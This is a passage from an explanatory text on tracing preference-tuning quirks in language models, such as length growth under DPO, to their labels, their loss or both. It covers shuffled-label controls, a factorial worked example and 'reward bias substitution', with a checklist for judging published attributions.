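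Mao and colleagues then tested whether the quality of the sampled answers explains the difference between checkpoints. They collected answers from the last pretraining checkpoint ("earlier" in the table) and the first mid-training checkpoint ("later"), gave the answers fixed random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on each set. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average gain in points | Best final score |
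|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same answers and the same rewards, so the starting model affects the gain through more than the answers it produces. The evidence is weaker for the earlier checkpoint's answers than for the later one's, because one of the 16 runs produced most of the average gain of 4.5 points. That run gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average.

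The prompt also mattered. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens and trained a mid-training checkpoint on random rewards 32 times. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best run raised the score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

These experiments suggest that training can bring out an ability the model already has, and that the prompt determines which one. Mao and colleagues do not settle on a mechanism and say that the model may only be learning to produce its answers more reliably. The same could happen with a quirk. If the quirk grows stronger under random rewards, an experimenter should repeat the test with another starting model and another prompt before attributing the change to the algorithm.

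### Shuffled-label controls

A shuffled-label control keeps the prompts, responses and training settings of the original run but breaks the link between the labels and the responses. Yuan, Lin and colleagues used one in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) to find out why training on human preferences makes models write less like people. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on human-written answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange, giving more weight to the answers that people had rated highly. The resulting models assigned lower probability to unseen human answers than models trained with equal weights did.

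Reversing the preferences also made human-like text less likely. Randomly reassigning the same weights among the answers to each question reduced its likelihood at least as much as the real preferences did. Uneven weights therefore caused the drop in human-likeness, regardless of which answers received them. Only the real preferences improved the model's ability to predict what people would prefer.

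If a question has two answers with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, the KL divergence from equal weights to these is 0.43, and swapping the weights doesn't change it. Without the shuffled runs, the researchers could have mistaken an effect of the weighting for an effect of human taste. The experiment used weighted fine-tuning, not DPO, so it doesn't show what DPO does with shuffled labels.

In DPO, the simplest shuffle flips a coin for every pair. The coin-flip derivation describes the average over all possible flips, but a training run uses only one set of them. By chance, that set will favour either longer or shorter answers, and the optimum magnifies this lean just as it magnifies a real one. Using the earlier estimate that growth equals the lean divided by $\beta$, and the spread of length gaps estimated for HH, the typical sizes at $\beta = 0.1$ are:

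| Number of pairs | Typical chance lean | Change in answer length at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.3 tokens | 33 tokens |
| 10,000 | 1.0 tokens | 10 tokens |
| 100,000 | 0.3 tokens | 3 tokens |

With 1,000 pairs, the chance lean is nearly as large as the real lean in HH, which is 3.9 tokens. The chance figures are probably too high, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in length and training may stop before the optimum. Still, a single shuffled run on a small dataset could easily produce longer answers by chance. Training for several epochs makes this worse, since the model can memorise the random labels. Choosing a new random label each time a pair comes up prevents memorisation.

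A second run with every label reversed also helps. If the random labels in the first run happen to favour longer answers, the reversed labels favour shorter ones by the same amount, so averaging the answer lengths from the two runs largely cancels the effect. If both runs lengthen answers, a chance preference in the labels is unlikely to be the cause.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. A standard t-test needs about 10 runs for an 80% chance of detecting an average change as large as the standard deviation between runs, and about 34 for a change half that size. Each run should have its own shuffle, because any one shuffle may favour or disfavour the quirk by chance, and reusing it with different training seeds would repeat that bias in every run.

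Detecting rare jumps takes even more runs. If one run in 16 changes dramatically, as in one row of Mao and colleagues' experiment, there is a 60% chance that none of eight runs will show such a change, and it would take 47 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The average and the full spread are therefore more informative than the best run.

An experimenter can also compare one run on the real labels with many runs on shuffled labels, say 19. If shuffling made no difference, the real run would have a 1 in 20 chance of giving the longest answers. Seeing it do so would be reasonable evidence that the real labels add length.

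To test whether the labels make answers longer because they favour length or for some other reason, the experimenter can group pairs by the size of their length gap and shuffle the labels within each group. The longer answer then wins as often as before, but in randomly chosen pairs. If the trained model's answers grow as much as with the real labels, the preference for length is enough to explain the growth. If they grow much less, the real labels must also reward something that tends to come with longer answers, such as more complete content.

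## Combine the tests and check the diagnosis with a fix

To find out how much of a quirk depends on both causes together, a researcher has to test every combination of labels and loss, because the shuffled-label and changed-loss tests each vary only one. This takes four kinds of training run: biased and neutral labels, each with DPO and with a loss that doesn't favour length. All four start from the same model and use the same prompts and settings, and each is repeated over several seeds. Lu and colleagues' SamPO experiment had this form, but used one-sided labels instead of neutral ones.

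### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. The starting model averages 200 tokens per answer, and the four kinds of run give these average lengths:

| | DPO | Length-neutral loss |
|---|---|---|
| Biased labels | 380 | 240 |
| Neutral labels | 260 | 205 |

DPO on the biased labels added 180 tokens. Switching to neutral labels reduced the increase by 120 tokens under DPO but by only 35 under the other loss. Switching from DPO to the other loss reduced it by 140 tokens with biased labels and by 55 with neutral ones.

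A researcher who changed only the labels would attribute 67% of the growth (120 of 180 tokens) to the data, while one who changed only the loss would attribute 78% (140 of 180) to the loss. Both calculations are right, but the shares add up to 145% because both include the same 85 tokens. Those tokens appear only when a model is trained on biased labels with DPO, so either change removes them.

Of the 180 tokens, 35 come from the labels alone, 55 from DPO alone, and 85 from the interaction between them, while 5 remain when both are neutral. The interaction can't be attributed to either cause alone. It also appears on a multiplicative scale, since the biased labels multiply length by 1.46 under DPO but by only 1.17 under the other loss.

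If one number per cause is required, the usual method is to average each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes could be made. This attributes 77.5 tokens to the labels and 97.5 to the loss. But the averaging splits the interaction equally between the two causes, which is only a convention. For a developer committed to DPO, the more useful figure is the 120 tokens that better labels would save.

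If DPO on neutral labels had given 205 tokens, the diagnosis would be that the loss only amplifies a bias in the labels. If the biased labels had given 205 tokens under the neutral loss, the diagnosis would be that the labels matter only in combination with DPO.

### Checking the grid itself

The run with neutral labels and the neutral loss checks whether that loss is actually neutral. If it had given 150 tokens, the loss would be acting as a length penalty, and the 140-token saving would overstate DPO's contribution. A second alternative loss is worth adding if the budget allows, because published length corrections remove very different amounts of growth.

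For the neutral labels, balanced data are better than coin flips. Assigning labels by coin flip would also remove everything else the model learns from them, which would change two things at once.

Measuring an interaction as precisely as a saving takes twice as many runs of each kind. If answer length has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs and there are $n$ runs of each kind, the standard error is $s\sqrt{2/n}$ for a saving and $2s/\sqrt{n}$ for the interaction. With $s = 15$ and four runs of each kind, these are 10.6 and 15 tokens. An interaction of 85 tokens would then be clear, but one of 20 could be noise.

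Real variation between runs can be smaller than that. Ferrara and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with three seeds per loss and report 95% intervals of ±4 to ±10 tokens for average length. But their runs all used the same labels. Runs with neutral labels should vary more, because each needs its own random balancing or shuffle.

### When the full grid is out of reach

Curci and colleagues say that changing stylistic features directly during training would establish a causal link but is impractical on a large, diverse dataset. They relied on statistics of the data instead, and used a length-normalised loss to control for length. When direct changes are impractical, researchers still have some less demanding options.

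If the researcher can do only one extra run, DPO on neutral labels is the best choice because it tests whether the loss lengthens answers on its own. In the example, this run would give 260 tokens, which would show that it does. The researcher still wouldn't know that most of the other 120 tokens also depended on DPO.

Short runs are another option. Park and colleagues saw most of the lengthening within the first tenth of an epoch, so four runs of that length would take less than half an epoch of training in total. However, short runs may miss effects of the loss that grow only after the log-ratios have moved.

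Small models can stand in for large ones, but not always reliably. When Ferrara and colleagues compared losses, the effect of their bias-adjusted loss on a 0.5-billion-parameter model was a good guide to its effect on an 8-billion-parameter one. But SamPO increased DPO's lengthening by 38% in the small model and by only 7% in the large one, which is within the noise. The two models also came from different families, and the researchers trained all of the small model's weights but only small added matrices in the large one.

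Private data limit what an outsider can establish:

| Available to the researcher | Most useful test | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Starting and tuned models | Compare their answers, and compute implicit rewards for pairs rewritten to differ only in length | Whether the preference came from the labels or the loss |
| Starting model and the name of the loss | Train with that loss on public pairs with neutral labels | What the private labels favour |
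| Starting model and reward model | Select the highest-reward answers without training | Why the reward model favours the quirk, and what training adds |
| Tuned model only | Measure the quirk | Its cause |

With OpenAI's goblin quirk, for example, any user could count the mentions of goblins in the model's answers, but only OpenAI could compare the rewards for answers with and without them.

### What a fix can confirm

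A diagnosis predicts what a fix will do. In the example, neutral labels should cut the answers from 380 tokens to about 260. If the grid used small models or short runs, applying the fix to the full model tests whether the diagnosis carries over. If the answers stay at 380 tokens, the diagnosis doesn't carry over.

Shorter answers alone are weak evidence for the diagnosis, since a length penalty shortens answers whatever made them long. The method in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* keeps the mix of features that raters valued, such as clarity or tone, constant over repeated rounds of training. It also reduced length bias, though it wasn't designed to. This suggests that features change together, so a researcher who has fixed one habit should check the others.

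The fix also requires a target, which can't be determined from the labels because they don't show how much of a shared preference is bias. By default, the method of Ferrara and colleagues keeps the feature as common as it was in the reference model, but a developer can choose another rate. A developer who returns answers to 200 tokens is therefore assuming that 200 was about right.

### Reward bias substitution

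Lamparth and colleagues use the name reward bias substitution for a fix that reduces one unwanted feature but shifts others, without making the answers better. Their main example is the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO with a public reward model, subtracting $\lambda/100$ from the reward for every token. The results are averages over four seeds:

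| | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance of being more confident in a right answer than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

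The stronger penalty cut the length by 34 tokens, as intended, but on open questions the model was wrong more often and its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Someone who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would miss both problems.

The proposed mechanism is that hedging makes answers longer. Reward models also tend to score confident answers higher, so a model pushed toward shorter answers can drop its qualifications without losing reward. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they suggest checking whether the reward rises with stated confidence when length is held fixed.

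The harm at $\lambda = 8$ is well supported, but its size is uncertain because the 95% interval for accuracy on open questions is 29 to 52%. The changes at $\lambda = 4$ could be noise. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, so most of the overconfidence comes from lost accuracy, and a shift towards confident wording doesn't fully explain that loss. The experiment covers only one starting model, one reward model and one set of prompts.

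The penalty was also very strong. With $\lambda = 8$ and $\beta = 0.02$, each extra token would make an answer about 55 times less likely under the optimal policy. That figure is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but a model that still wrote 170 tokens must have been far from the optimum. A weaker penalty might do less damage.

Ferrara and colleagues found a possible second case with DPO. When they trained with R-DPO at $\alpha = 0.02$, answers collapsed to 138 tokens, and the share with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO and 58% before tuning. They conclude that the pressure on length had moved to formatting. They adjusted the Markdown rate for length, but too few long answers may have remained for the adjustment to be reliable. At a quarter of that strength, the rate was 63%, about the same as under DPO.

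### Why a fixed test set can't tell

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can show whether a bias is gone or has moved, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer.

In a simple version of the proof, a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weight, but only quality matters to users. The fix deletes the length term. On a test set where the three features are unrelated, the corrected reward no longer depends on length and depends on confidence and quality exactly as before, so the fix looks perfect.

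The effect of training depends on how the features go together in the starting model's own answers. If the features follow a normal distribution with variance 1, deleting the length term changes the optimal policy's average confidence by minus the correlation between confidence and length, divided by $\beta$. The same rule gives the change in quality. With $\beta = 1$, four starting models could give these results:

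| Correlation of confidence with length | Correlation of quality with length | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident ones |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the fix and the test set are the same in all four rows, so every test-set score is the same too. The difference shows up only in the trained models' answers.

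The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where this table has −0.5. With +0.5, the second unwanted feature becomes *less* common after the fix. Lamparth and colleagues still count that as substitution if quality doesn't improve, because their definition covers a change in either direction. Reversing the sign gives the more worrying case, and the argument works the same way.

The proof covers corrections to a reward, including the implicit reward of a model already trained with DPO. Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion for changes to the DPO loss or its data, but don't prove it. Their remedy applies in every case, since it only requires comparing answers from the models trained with and without the fix.

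They also found the problem in a published correction from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), which fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. For five reward models, this cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of answers. But best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Several reward models had switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. The quality of the selected answers changed only slightly, falling for two reward models, rising for two and staying about the same for one.

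### Thirty published methods and what to measure

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence to confirm that it succeeded. With five methods, answer quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. For another twelve, the developers reported better answers but not what happened to other unwanted features. For the remaining thirteen, the developers didn't measure the method's effect on answer quality, or didn't separate it from the effects of other changes. None of the developers of the 30 methods had checked the confidence of the tuned model's answers.

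Many of these methods may work well despite the lack of proof, but the review changes how to read some of the evidence on length. R-DPO is among the five because its win rate on TL;DR at $\beta = 0.05$ was about 45%, compared with 56% for DPO. Park and colleagues called that drop insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. SamPO and SimPO are among the thirteen.

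They mainly recommend measuring a model's answers after optimization, with and without the fix. Best-of-N selection or a short training run is enough optimization. The measurements should cover quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The judge of quality should be independent of the reward used in training.

They also recommend testing at least two unrelated starting models and reporting the spread of reward scores before and after the fix. If a fix halves every reward difference, the rankings stay the same, but the optimal policy changes as if $\beta$ had doubled, and that alone could shrink a quirk.

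When a fix lowers quality, they suggest repeating it at partial strength. If a weaker version improves the answers, the original fix was too strong, but if every version makes them worse, the fix is removing something useful. For a fix that shortens answers, the second result would mean the raters had good reason to prefer the longer ones.

Even a thorough set of measurements covers only the features chosen for measurement. Ferrara and colleagues planted two name biases in a model but specified only one of them to their correction method. The method removed only part of that bias, and the other stayed in the model.

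### A checklist for published attributions

When a paper says that a quirk comes from the data or from the loss, these questions help to judge the claim:

- Did the researchers measure the starting model on the same prompts, with the same length limit?
- If they call the labels neutral, does the size of the length gap still predict the label, overall or within one kind of prompt?
- Did they change the labels and the loss separately and together? If not, the share they give to one cause may include the interaction.
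- Does the alternative loss leave length alone on neutral labels, or does it shorten answers whatever the cause?
- Did the compared models learn the other preferences equally well, and move equally far from the reference model?
- Is the effect larger than the variation between seeds, with a new shuffle for each neutral run?
- Does the result hold for a second starting model?
- After the fix, did they check quality and other habits in the tuned model's own answers?
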